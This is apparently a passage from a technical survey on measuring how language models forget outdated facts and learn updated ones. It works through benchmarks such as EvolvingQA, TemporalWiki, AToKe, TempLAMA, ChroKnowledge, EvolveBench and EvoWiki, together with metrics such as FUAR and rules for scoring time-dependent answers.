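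Accuracy on outdated answers can be low because the model replaced its old facts or because it never had them. To tell which, a tester needs the model's answers to the same questions from before and after the update. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) makes a similar comparison between training steps, and counts an example as forgotten when the model classifies it correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. An example that the model never got right counts as neither forgotten nor remembered.

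For edited facts, the outdated answer is the one that was correct before the update. The table below splits the well-updated model's 100 answers by what it answered before the update, using invented numbers that add up to the earlier totals.

| Before updating | After: updated | After: outdated | After: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 46 | 6 | 8 | 60 |
| Updated | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
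| Other | 21 | 2 | 12 | 35 |
| **Total** | **72** | **8** | **20** | **100** |

Only the 60 questions in the top row can show whether the model forgot an old fact. On these, the model replaced the old answer 46 times (77%), kept it 6 times (10%) and lost it without learning the new one 8 times (13%). The model didn't give the old answer to the 35 questions in the third row to begin with, so they can show learning but not forgetting. It got 21 of them right after the update.

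For the damaged model, the same 60 questions might split into 2 old-to-new, 3 old-to-old and 55 old-to-other. It repeats the old answer less often than the well-updated model, 5% of the time against 10%, but the old-to-other column shows that in 92% of cases it has replaced a formerly correct answer with one that was never right or with no answer at all.

The two questions that moved from "other" to "outdated" may have done so because newer articles often mention the previous holder of a post, so training on them can teach a model the old name for the first time. Accuracy on outdated answers alone would not distinguish these two questions from the six whose answers the model never updated.

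In the top row, Kim and colleagues' starting model, before any further training, gave the exact outdated answer to 2.3% of the March questions (about 168 out of 7,293). No method of updating could therefore have lowered its outdated accuracy by more than 2.3 points. A fall to zero would have meant progress on those 168 questions but given no evidence about the other 7,125.

Researchers who study conflicting documents restrict their tests in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) stores a current and a superseded answer for each of its 317 questions. For each model, it defines the set of questions the model answered correctly without any document, to test whether an outdated document changes those answers. In an update experiment, researchers instead select questions to which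 the model gave the old answer, because they want to know whether new training removes it.

Any selection of this kind depends on how the tester words the question. If a model can give the old answer but doesn't with the wording used, the tester will mistakenly put the question in the "other" row. Asking each question in several wordings before the update would catch some of these cases, but it would require more runs.

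Answers also change for reasons unrelated to the facts. When Öncel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on newer web pages, its answers went from wrong to right on 8.2% of the true/false questions about news from before its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 8.5%. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, although about one answer in six had changed. A second before-and-after table, for questions whose correct answers did not change, would show how often the model's answers change anyway, and so how many of the old-to-other changes on edited questions are due to the update.

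Asking two models the same questions also makes it easier to tell whether a difference between them is more than luck. The standard method is McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the two models' results differ. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, one of two experimental conditions produced the current answer on 41 questions where the other did not, and the reverse never happened. If the conditions were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result would be below one in a trillion.

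The damaged and well-updated models differ much less on outdated answers, 3 against 8, than on updated answers, 3 against 72. No matter how the outdated answers overlap, the exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.06, so the damaged model's apparent lead on them may well be due to chance. The difference in updated answers is clearly not due to chance.

### One ratio for forgetting and learning

Jang and colleagues wanted a single number to compare ways of updating a model, and proposed FUAR, short for "forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio". Let $I$, $U$ and $A$ be the model's scores on their sets of time-invariant, updated and new facts. For a single update,

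$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\max(0,\; I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}})}{\max(0,\; U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) + \max(0,\; A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})}.$$

The formula divides what the model lost by what it gained, so lower is better. If the denominator is zero, the result is reported as "no gain" and ranked as the worst possible. For several updates in a row, the formula adds up losses and gains relative to each earlier stage that has its own test of time-invariant facts.

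In their main experiment, T5 scored 24.17% on time-invariant facts before the update and 12.89% after ordinary further training on news articles. Its score rose from 1.62% to 10.17% on updated facts and from about 1.88% to 3.77% on new ones. That gives

$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{11.28}{8.55 + 1.89} \approx 1.08.$$

They also tried a version that left T5's encoder unchanged and added a small second encoder for the new text. It lost only 3.88 points on time-invariant facts and gained 11.04 and 2.77 points on the other two sets, for a FUAR of 0.28.

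The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) interprets a FUAR of 1 as one time-invariant fact forgotten, on average, for each fact updated or acquired. That is true only if the test sets are equally large. The set of time-invariant facts has 17,474 items, so T5's loss of 11.28 points is about 1,971 facts. The model gained about 79 of 924 updated facts and 15 of 797 new ones, so it lost about 21 test facts for each one it gained. Both this ratio and the FUAR of 1.08 depend on which facts the researchers put in the test, so neither measures the rate for everything the model knew. FUAR is more useful for comparing methods on the same three sets.

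A ratio like FUAR doesn't show how much a model learned. In an experiment with GPT-2, a method that mixed some of the old training text back in got the best possible FUAR, 0, because the model forgot nothing. But its score on new facts rose only from 4.3% to 5.57%, the smallest gain of the six methods. A method that learned more but forgot a little would rank below it.

FUAR correctly handles the damaged model from the 100-question example, which would have ranked first on outdated accuracy. The model's updated accuracy fell from 5% to 3%, so it adds nothing to FUAR's denominator, and its result is "no gain" unless the model learned some new facts.

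FUAR's weakness is that it doesn't count outdated answers. Two models could each give 72 updated answers, the first with 25 outdated and 3 other answers, and the second with 3 outdated and 25 other answers. If they also score the same on time-invariant and new facts, they have the same FUAR, even though the first model will mislead users far more often by naming former office-holders.

For example, Jang and colleagues recorded T5's answer to a question about the president of the euro zone's central bank after each of four passes through the news articles. With ordinary training, it answered "Mario Draghi" after the first pass, "Yves Le Maire" after the second (probably a garbled version of Bruno Le Maire, then the French finance minister), and "Mario Draghi" again after the fourth. These answers all score zero on updated facts, so FUAR is the same whether the model ends training with the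 old president or with someone who never held the post. Because annotators recorded an old answer for each updated fact, anyone with the model's answers could also measure accuracy on outdated answers without writing new questions.

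## When is the old answer still right?

It will always be true that Mario Draghi was president of the European Central Bank in 2017, but a test of updated knowledge may store his name as the outdated answer and reward a model for never giving it. A model that had lost the name would score zero, the best possible result, but it couldn't say who ran the bank in 2017, name Christine Lagarde's predecessor, or work out whose decisions a 2015 newspaper article describes. Kim and colleagues write of overwriting and removing outdated knowledge, and a developer who took those words literally would make a model worse at answering questions about the past.

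Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, raise this objection to knowledge editing, methods that change single facts in a model without retraining it. They argue that a model can discard an answer that was always wrong, but should keep one that was right until the world changed, because it is still true of the past.

The target of zero applies only to questions about the present. One old fact can therefore produce a test question whose answer should change and another whose answer should not. Jang and colleagues' question about Cristiano Ronaldo's team in 2010 is of the second kind.

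### Erasing a fact or dating it

This reply supports the target, but a low outdated accuracy does not show whether the model has learned that the old answer belongs to an earlier period or has lost the old answer. A tester can find out by asking the same question about two dates. The table shows four possible results for the central bank.

| As of December 2020 | As of June 2017 | What happened to the old fact |
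|---|---|---|
| Lagarde | Draghi | The model dated it |
| Lagarde | Lagarde | The new answer replaced it for every date |
| Lagarde | A wrong name, or "I don't know" | The model lost it |
| Draghi | Draghi | The model was not updated |

Updated and outdated accuracy come from the question about 2020 alone, so the top three results all look like a perfect update.

As with any measure of forgetting, the tester should also ask the 2017 question before the update. The correct answers for the past date and for today must also differ. "Who was the US president in 2018?" is now a poor choice because a model that answers "Donald Trump" for every date gets both questions right.

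A tester who builds pairs by adding dates to an existing test set needs records of when each fact was true. Wikipedia recorded Azerbaijan's new rank on the Human Development Index months late, so EvolvingQA stores 88th for February 2023, when the correct answer was already 91st. If a change corrected an error, such as a miscounted rank, the corrected answer is right for both dates.

### Edits that must keep the old fact

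Yin and colleagues built a benchmark, AToKe, to test whether a model can still recall old facts after an edit. They took 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the successive heads of a government, from YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia. In each chain, they found the most recent fact that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could recall. They then edited the next fact into the model and asked it about both periods. They sometimes had to invent the successor, which also ensured that GPT-J could not have learned it in training.

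ROME and MEMIT update a fact by finding the weights behind it and changing them directly. After one edit with ROME, the model correctly answered 99.99% of questions about the new period but only 2.41% of questions about the old one. For MEMIT, the figures were 99.66% and 2.22%. The edits included the dates, so missing dates don't explain the low scores on the old period. Ignorance is not a good explanation either, because the researchers had selected facts that GPT-J could recall.

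They then edited the old fact back in alongside the new one, each with its dates, and also trained the model to produce the dates from the fact. With MEMIT, accuracy on the old period rose to only 30.3%, while accuracy on the new period fell to 86.4%. With ROME, accuracy on the old period reached only 20.3%, with almost no loss on the new one.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, offer an explanation. When Llama 3 8B reads a question, its early layers retrieve information about the subject, and later layers use the date to choose among the possible answers. The editing methods change the early layers. There, the model's internal state for the subject is nearly the same whichever date the question contains, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). If $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights, and $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$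 are the internal states for the two dates, then

$$\lVert \Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}} \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert \cdot \lVert k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}} \rVert.$$

The closer the two states are, the less an edit of a given size can affect one date differently from the other. Separating the dates is hard but not impossible even at a cosine similarity of 0.97, because two vectors of equal length still differ by about a quarter of that length ($\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.97} \approx 0.245$). Huang and colleagues' claim that this is a geometric limit no better training objective could remove is therefore too strong.

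Their own method makes a single edit, chosen so that the model gives the new answer for the later date, the old answer for the earlier date, and the new answer when the question has no date. They tested it on TimeConflict, a set of 22,708 Wikidata facts that changed after January 2023. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama 3 8B on a sample of 1,000. AlphaEdit, an older editing method, received the old and new facts as separate edits.

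| | Before editing | AlphaEdit | PRISM Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer for the later date | 9.5 | 43.6 | 59.2 |
| Old answer for the earlier date | 15.7 | 49.6 | 60.8 |
| Both of these right | 2.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 |
| New answer with no date given | 9.2 | 34.1 | 61.7 |

With PRISM Edit, the model got about 60% of the facts right for each date, but only 37.4% right for both. By subtraction, it got only the new answer right for 21.8%, only the old one for 23.4%, and neither for 17.4%. The per-date averages that most benchmarks report would not show this breakdown.

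The results are less informative about whether old memories survive. The model gave the old answer to only 15.7% of the questions before editing and 60.8% afterwards, so the edit itself must have taught it most of those old facts. Measuring survival would have required a score for only the facts the model knew beforehand, which Yin and colleagues in effect reported.

Another of their experiments shows why the question without a date is also necessary. In a test on 100 facts, a version of the method without training on undated questions got both dated questions right for 61 facts, but the undated question right for only 39. So for at least 22 facts, the model named the right holder of the post for each period but failed to name the current holder when the question had no date.

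*TEMPLE-MQA*, the method in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024), stores edits in a graph outside the model instead of changing its weights. Each entry has a start and end date, so adding a new fact ends the old one's period without deleting it. The model uses the graph to answer questions that take several steps.

Ordinary further training can also make a model forget older facts. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on dated questions about events before 2024 and events from 2024 and 2025, then trained it on the recent events with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights. Accuracy on recent events with a single date rose from 11% to 71%, while accuracy on older events fell from 46% to 35%. The percentages fit a set of 111 older questions, which would make the drop about 12 questions. Accuracy on unrelated commonsense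 questions also fell, from 45.5% to 40.3%, so part of the loss may be general damage rather than new facts displacing old ones. ROME did much worse, lowering the original model's accuracy to 11% on older events and 3% on recent ones.

### Training on dated text

A developer could also give the model dates during training. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) is an early attempt at this. Ordinary training drops a document's date, so "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" become competing answers to the same question. If each text starts with its year, they answer different questions, and learning one need not weaken the other.

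The researchers took a million news articles from each year and trained T5 models on those from 2010 to 2018, hiding names and dates for the model to fill in. One model got the articles without dates, and another got them with a prefix such as "year: 2014". For comparison, they also trained nine models, one for each year.

The TempLAMA test has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements from Wikidata, each paired with a year between 2010 and 2020. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" appears for both 2012 and 2019. The metric is token F1.

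| Training | 2010–18 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained for closed-book questions, no news | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| News without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| News with the year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Most of the gain came from the news itself. Adding the year contributed 1.5 points for 2010–18 and 2.4 for 2019–20. The models couldn't predict facts that changed after 2018, and the gain for 2019–20 came from answers that had stayed the same. The benefit of adding the year also depended on model size. Averaged over all years, it was zero for a model with 110 million parameters and 2.1 points for one with 11 billion.

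For 2014, the model without dates gave the quarterback Peyton Manning's team as the Indianapolis Colts and Theresa May's position as prime minister. The model with dates correctly answered Denver Broncos and Home Secretary. Manning had left the Colts in 2012, and May did not become prime minister until 2016, so the undated model's answers were sometimes too old for the question and sometimes too recent. It seems to have given whichever answer was best known over the whole period.

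The dates helped most when the researchers updated the models with articles from 2019. The undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010–18 with every mixture of old and new articles they tried. The dated model lost very little on the older years when at most 60% of the training examples came from 2019. With an even mixture, it needed 10,000 more training steps to match a model trained on all the years for 300,000 steps.

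A publication date is only a rough guide to when a fact was true, since a 2014 article may describe a 1998 World Cup match. Only 3.9% of the sentences in the news data mentioned a year from the training period, so the prefix had to supply an approximate date for nearly all the rest. A year can also be too coarse. Draghi left the European Central Bank at the end of October 2019 and Lagarde succeeded him the next day, so both names are correct for "2019". Dhingra and colleagues accept any answer whose period overlaps the year, so a model can answer that question correctly without knowing that the president changed. TempLAMA also gives a year with every question, so it doesn't test how a model answers a user who mentions no date.

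### Asking about many dates

Two dates show whether a model separates the old answer from the new one, but not how far its knowledge of the history goes. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ChroKnowledge*, asked 11 models about each fact year by year. Their set of general facts covers 2010 to 2023, with 8,330 facts that changed in that period and 8,302 that did not. They repeated each question with five sets of worked examples, then grouped the facts by the pattern of right answers:

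- Known: right for every year.
- Partial Known: right for some years, with gaps.
- Cut-off: right only before a certain year, or only after it.
- Unknown: never right.

In one odd gap, a model correctly placed the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012 but put him at FC Groningen in 2011. The Cut-off group is less useful here because it combines opposite faults. A model that is right about the central bank only until 2019 needs newer training text, while one that is right only from 2020 has lost the earlier answers.

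Park and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps by adding the model's own answers for nearby years to the prompt. For answers that had stayed the same, the share of Known facts rose by 11.5 points in biomedicine and 2.8 points among general facts. For general facts whose answers changed, the average gain was 0.4 points. When a fact hasn't changed, a correct answer for a nearby year is also correct for the year in question, so the model may only have had to copy it.

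The benchmark fills gaps in its answer key by carrying the last recorded answer forward. In the paper's example, Ronaldo is recorded at Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018, so the key lists Manchester United for 2010 to 2017. But he moved to Real Madrid in the summer of 2009. If the benchmark's records have gaps like this, a model that correctly answers Real Madrid for those eight years would be marked wrong.

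*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the histories of countries, companies, athletes and organisations, and checked for mistakes in both directions. GPT-4o correctly answered 72% of questions about a particular past date when given no other text. When the questions came with a passage about the current holder, written by GPT-4o, its accuracy fell to 57%, and that of Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, fell from 48% to 10%. Phi-4 named the person or team in the passage in 78% of its answers, compared with 7% without the passage.

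The reverse test added a passage about a former holder to questions about the present. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 62% and Phi-4's from 51% to 43%. Across five models, the average relative drop was 48% for past questions with new passages and 18% for present questions with old ones. A test that checks only for outdated answers to present questions would miss the larger drop. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the passages.

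Some dated questions have no answer. Zhu and colleagues asked about years before the subject existed and about 2050, and counted "Unknown" as correct. Llama 3 8B answered "Unknown" to 62% of the questions about impossible past dates but 2% of those about 2050. Qwen2.5 7B did so for 96% and 98%, but it answered only 33% of the ordinary dated questions correctly. A tester needs scores on both the ordinary and the unanswerable questions, since a model that says "Unknown" very readily would do well on the unanswerable ones.

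### Scoring rules for the unclear cases

**The question leaves the time open.** A present-tense question without a date, such as "Who is the president of the European Central Bank?", should be scored against the date of the reference records. Huang and colleagues do this, and it matches what most users mean. An answer such as "As of 2018, Mario Draghi" should go in a separate class, because it is true and its date shows the user that it may be old. If the question is in the past tense, as in "Which club did Lionel Messi play for?", any of his clubs is correct, and the question should not count toward outdated accuracy.

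A tester who only wants to know whether a model has learned a relation at all would object that the first rule is too strict. Dhingra and colleagues note that earlier tests of factual knowledge accepted answers from any period. A tester who cares about users might object that the rule is too lenient, since someone who gets "As of 2018, Mario Draghi" still doesn't know who the president is. A separate class lets each tester calculate the score they prefer.

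**The change adds an answer.** When the old answer stays valid beside a new one, the label should depend on the date in the question:

| Answer | Question about the later date | Question about the earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (Ronaldo: Portugal) | Correct | Correct |
| Added (Ronaldo: Al-Nassr) | Correct | Too early |
| Dropped (Ronaldo: Juventus) | Outdated | Correct |

Under this rule, a model that answers "Portugal" both times is right both times, even if it doesn't know about the transfer. To measure learning, it is better to report separately how often the model names an added answer than to exclude the kept answers, which would mark a true answer wrong. Researchers could also ask the model to list every valid answer, which is a fairer test of knowledge but requires a complete record for each date.

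A reply that gives the old answer and then the change, such as "It was in Bình Dương, which has since merged into Ho Chi Minh City", should count as correct whether the question is about the present or about the time before the reform. A reply that lists both names without making clear which is current should be in a separate class.

Phan and Nguyen had good reasons to require the new name alone in their main score. They had asked the models for just the name, and a fixed rule gives the same score every time. But when they labelled 200 replies by hand, without seeing the program's labels, they agreed with each other on 97%, while one agreed with the program on 93% and the other on 92%. Most of the disagreements came from this kind of reply, because the program judged the first name and they judged the one given as the final answer. The program's labels would suit a delivery company that copies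 the model's reply straight into an address form, since even a correct explanation would make the address unusable.

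## What happens to the scores when a model is updated?

Kim and colleagues built EvolvingQA to test whether further training replaces old facts with new ones. In 2023 they ran the test on T5-large, a Google model with 737 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They first trained it on all of English Wikipedia as of February 2023, then on each month's changed text from March to August. After each month's training, they made a copy of the model, trained the copy briefly on 80,000 questions about unchanged topics so that it would give short answers, and scored it on that month's questions.

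They compared three ways of training. Full training adjusts every weight in the model. K-Adapter adds small new layers, and LoRA adds small trainable matrices to existing layers. With K-Adapter and LoRA, they also froze T5's encoder, which reads the input, and kept training the decoder, which writes the answer. The table gives exact-match scores in percent. The starting model got no further training, so its scores vary only because the questions change from month to month.

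| Score | Method | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Starting model | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| | Full training | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| | K-Adapter | 4.64 | 4.55 | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.43 | 4.45 |
| | LoRA | 4.65 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.39 | 4.35 | 4.37 |
| New | Starting model | 4.82 | 4.97 | 4.41 | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.03 |
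| | Full training | 5.23 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.78 | 4.68 | 3.43 |
| | K-Adapter | 5.52 | 5.42 | 4.83 | 5.29 | 5.42 | 4.25 |
| | LoRA | 5.57 | 5.32 | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.46 | 4.13 |
| Edited: outdated answer | Starting model | 2.30 | 2.19 | 2.68 | 2.21 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| | Full training | 2.43 | 2.15 | 2.82 | 1.96 | 2.70 | 2.10 |
| | K-Adapter | 2.44 | 2.68 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.80 | 2.58 |
| | LoRA | 2.64 | 2.53 | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.65 | 2.55 |
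| Edited: updated answer | Starting model | 2.41 | 2.27 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| | Full training | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.47 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| | K-Adapter | 2.43 | 2.79 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| | LoRA | 2.64 | 2.87 | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.70 | 2.54 |

Full training reduced accuracy on unchanged facts the most, from 5.17% to 3.11%, or from about 2,560 correct answers to 1,540 out of 49,504. That drop is far too large to be sampling error, and about two-thirds of it occurred in the first update. K-Adapter and LoRA each lost about half a percentage point in March and very little afterwards. Both methods also froze the encoder, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the added weights from the benefit of freezing the encoder.

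Full training raised scores on new facts in March but lowered them in every later month. By August, the model that had trained on six months of changes answered 3.43% of that month's new questions, while the model with no text from after February answered 4.03%. Kim and colleagues suggest that training all the weights month by month blurs together facts from different months. A simpler explanation is that the model got worse at answering questions in general, as its scores on unchanged facts suggest.

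K-Adapter and LoRA scored higher than the starting model on new facts in every month, but never by more than 0.75 points. That gain is very small for such a favourable test, since every answer is a name, date or number that the model had just been trained to fill in.

On the edited questions, updated and outdated accuracy both stayed between 2% and about 3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods neither forget outdated knowledge nor learn updated knowledge.

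### Was there anything to forget?

The experiment supports the conclusion about learning much better than the conclusion about forgetting. Before any update, the starting model gave the outdated answer to 2.30% of the March questions and the updated answer to 2.41%. If it had learned many old facts from the February copy of Wikipedia, the outdated score would have been much higher than the updated one. The nearly equal scores suggest that most matches were lucky guesses or answers that the wording gave away.

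The differences between months are mostly noise. In June, full training lowered outdated accuracy from 2.21% to 1.96%, the lowest figure in the table, but June has only 1,708 edited questions, so the difference is about four questions. For a score near 2.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points in June and July and about 0.3 points in March and August, which have many more questions. Adding up all 23,283 edited questions makes the comparison clearer:

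| | Starting model | Full training | K-Adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 577 | 535 | 595 | 615 |
| Updated answers | 556 | 515 | 619 | 621 |
| Prefers the outdated answer when given only two options | 53.4% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 52.0% |

If the models' answers are independent, two counts of this size need to differ by about 66 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. LoRA's gain of 65 updated answers is just under that limit, and every other change from the starting model is smaller. A paired test would be more sensitive because the models answered the same questions, but it would require the individual answers. Each result also comes from a single training run, and a second run could have given somewhat different scores.

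The last row of the table comes from the forced choice between the two stored answers. It is more sensitive because every question counts, including those where the model would have written something else. If the starting model knew some of the old answers and was equally likely to pick either option on the rest, it would need to know about 7% of the old answers to reach 53.4%, since 0.07 + 0.93/2 ≈ 0.53. That is about 1,600 facts, which may be an overestimate if the outdated answers are shorter.

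After the updates, the preference for the outdated answer fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points, so further training seems to have helped slightly. But the experiment can't show how a model that had firmly learned an old fact would respond, because this model had learned so few of them. Bad questions alone don't explain the low scores, since a T5 model gave the updated answer to 17% to 29% of the questions when a search system supplied passages.

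### Why edited text might teach a model less

Kim and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training process. A gradient tells the training program how much and in which direction to change each weight, so a passage that produces small gradients changes the model little. They took passages from the March text, calculated the gradients $G$ for the starting model, and summarised their size with the Frobenius norm:

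$$\lVert G \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}.$$

Passages with edited facts had much smaller norms than passages with new facts, and many were close to zero. The researchers found a similar pattern for the April text with the model already trained on the March changes. They suggest that an edited passage produces little change because it looks much like the earlier version, which the model has already learned.

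This is plausible for the passage as a whole but less so for the fact that changed. Suppose the model has to fill in one hidden word. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that word, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. If the model has no idea, its probabilities are spread thinly over many words and the gradient vector has a length of about 1. If it gives the old answer a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.001, the length is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.999^2} \approx 1.34$. If it already gives the correct word 0.95, the length is below 0.1. So a firmly held old answer should produce a larger correction than ignorance does, at least at this final step of the model.

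The small gradient norms more likely come from the rest of the passage. In one published training example, about the Memphis Tigers football team, the program hid 29 names, dates and numbers. If an editor had changed one of them and the model could already predict most of the others, the average gradient would be small even though the changed item's gradient was large.

The gradient explanation also fits poorly with the results on new facts. These facts produced much larger gradients, yet the best method gained less than one point on them. Kim and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to enlarge the gradients for edited passages and see whether the model then learned the updated answers.

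Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024), in *Train-Attention*, blame ordinary training for giving every word equal weight. In the sentence "The president of the US is Biden", only the last word carries news. Learning to predict "US" after "The president of the" mostly repeats what the model already knows, and those extra adjustments can damage other knowledge. Their method uses a second, smaller model to predict a weight $w_i$ for each token $x_i$, and the main model then trains on the weighted loss

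$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The smaller model learns to choose weights that help the main model answer related questions afterwards. With Llama 2 7B as the main model, this method did better than the existing continual-learning methods in the comparison.

Equal weighting can't fully explain the EvolvingQA results, because T5's training there hid mostly names, dates and numbers, and so already focused on the informative words. But that training would still have given all 29 items in the Memphis passage the same weight if only one had changed.

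To make sure the model had something to forget, Seo and colleagues also built a test from 500 facts that it got right, to measure forgetting, and 500 that it got wrong, to measure learning. Because the first score starts at 100% and can only fall, while the second starts at zero and can only rise, random changes in the answers will look like forgetting and learning. The facts to learn come from types of relation that can change over time, but the test doesn't require that any of them did change, so a wrong answer before training may be outdated or may never have been correct.

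### Numbers and dates

Kim and colleagues sorted the questions into eight answer types. After full training, accuracy on edited questions was close to zero for numbers and dates in every month, and they conclude that such answers are especially hard to update. On new questions, the model did better with places, works of art, and group names such as nationalities and languages.

Guessing would produce much the same pattern. A question about someone's nationality has a few dozen plausible answers, and the person's name often hints at the right one. A question about a town's population has thousands, and exact match gives no credit for a close answer. Showing that numbers are harder to update would also require the starting model's scores for each category, but the published breakdown covers only full training.

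When the researchers began each question with a phrase such as "As of May 2023," accuracy fell considerably. On questions that asked for a date, the models tended to repeat the date from the prompt. The format may partly explain this, if the 80,000 practice questions did not begin with a date.

### Earlier experiments where updated accuracy rose

In 2021, two years before EvolvingQA, Jang and colleagues updated a T5 model of the same size much more successfully. They trained it on a year of news articles, going through them four times. The scores are again exact match percentages.

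| | Time-invariant facts | Updated facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| Ordinary further training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 |
| Old training text mixed in | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 |
| K-Adapter (two added layers) | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 |

On the 2021 test, every method raised updated accuracy by several points, while the EvolvingQA scores hardly moved. The 2021 test was easier partly because its items are sentences with a blank, the format T5 is trained on, while EvolvingQA uses questions. News articles also repeat facts, so dozens may name a new prime minister, while a Wikipedia edit often states the new fact in a single sentence.

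These results are also the opposite of what the gradient explanation predicts. Ordinary training added 8.55 points on updated facts but only 1.89 on new ones, so facts that conflicted with the old text were easier to learn than facts without an earlier version. The two sets contain different facts, which may account for some of the gap.

Mixing in old text is a standard way to reduce forgetting, but here it protected time-invariant facts only slightly and roughly halved the gain on updated ones. The old text still contained the old answers, so training on it probably reinforced the facts that the news was supposed to replace.

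Seeing the same articles repeatedly also increased forgetting. When the researchers went through a random tenth of the news eight times, ordinary training took a fifth as many steps as in the main experiment but left accuracy on time-invariant facts lower, at 11.86%. They then split this smaller collection into an earlier and a later half. After training on the earlier half, the model correctly filled in 20.60% of the blanks about new facts from those months, up from 8.69%. After it also trained on the later half, that score fell to 14.37%, a loss of about half of the earlier gain.

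TemporalWiki, by Jang and colleagues, measured the perplexity of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), where lower is better. One month of training on only the changed text lowered perplexity on changed facts from 365 to 284 and raised it on unchanged facts from 386 to 409. After the fourth update, perplexity was still much lower than the starting model's on changed facts (365 against 452) but higher on unchanged ones (392 against 357). With K-Adapter, perplexity on unchanged facts stayed below the starting model's in all four months. On changed facts, K-Adapter's gains were similar to or slightly smaller than those of ordinary training in three months and clearly larger in the other, when its perplexity was 333 against 368 for ordinary training.

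These are signs of learning, but they don't show that the model would give the new answer. For example, if the probability of a player's new team rises from 0.001 to 0.003 while his old team stays at 0.2, perplexity on the changed fact improves greatly, but the model still names the old team.

### When outdated answers increase

EvoWiki is a better test of forgetting because the models tested on it could already give many of the old answers. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B Mistral model on current Wikipedia articles, on questions and answers generated from those articles, or on both.

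For evolved facts, the outdated rate is the looser score in brackets minus the score for the current answer, provided that the looser score accepts both current and outdated answers. The table's note describes it as covering "all answers that contain outdated answers", which could mean outdated answers alone, but it must accept both. When Llama received the correct sentence, it scored 75.24 (83.47). If the bracketed figure covered outdated answers alone, more than half the replies would have to name both answers, because the two figures add up to almost 159%. The bracketed figure is also higher than the other one in every row.

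The next table gives the results of the subtraction for questions that need only one fact. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Stable facts | Evolved: current answer | Evolved: outdated answer | Outdated share | Uncharted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 31.6 | 7.0 | 17.7 | 72 | 10.8 |
| Llama, articles | 35.8 | 8.8 | 19.3 | 69 | 15.1 |
| Llama, questions | 37.0 | 8.5 | 19.6 | 70 | 15.2 |
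| Llama, questions then articles | 38.6 | 10.2 | 20.9 | 67 | 17.3 |
| Mistral, no further training | 29.8 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 71 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, articles | 35.4 | 9.6 | 19.0 | 66 | 15.0 |
| Mistral, questions | 38.3 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 64 | 16.3 |

Training on current text made the models give outdated answers more often. The percentages fit a set of 1,337 questions. At that size, Llama's best version gave 44 more current answers than the original model and 44 more outdated ones. Mistral, after training on questions, gave 66 more current answers and 73 more outdated ones. Mistral's increase in outdated answers is too large to be chance, and the outdated rate also rose in every other version.

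One likely reason is that the training improved the models' recall in general, as the higher scores on stable facts suggest, so they could state old facts that they had already learned but could not state before. Training on current articles can also teach a model outdated answers, because these articles contain a lot of history. For example, an article on a former footballer who is now a driving instructor will mention his football career. Tang and colleagues did not require the old answer to be absent from the current article.

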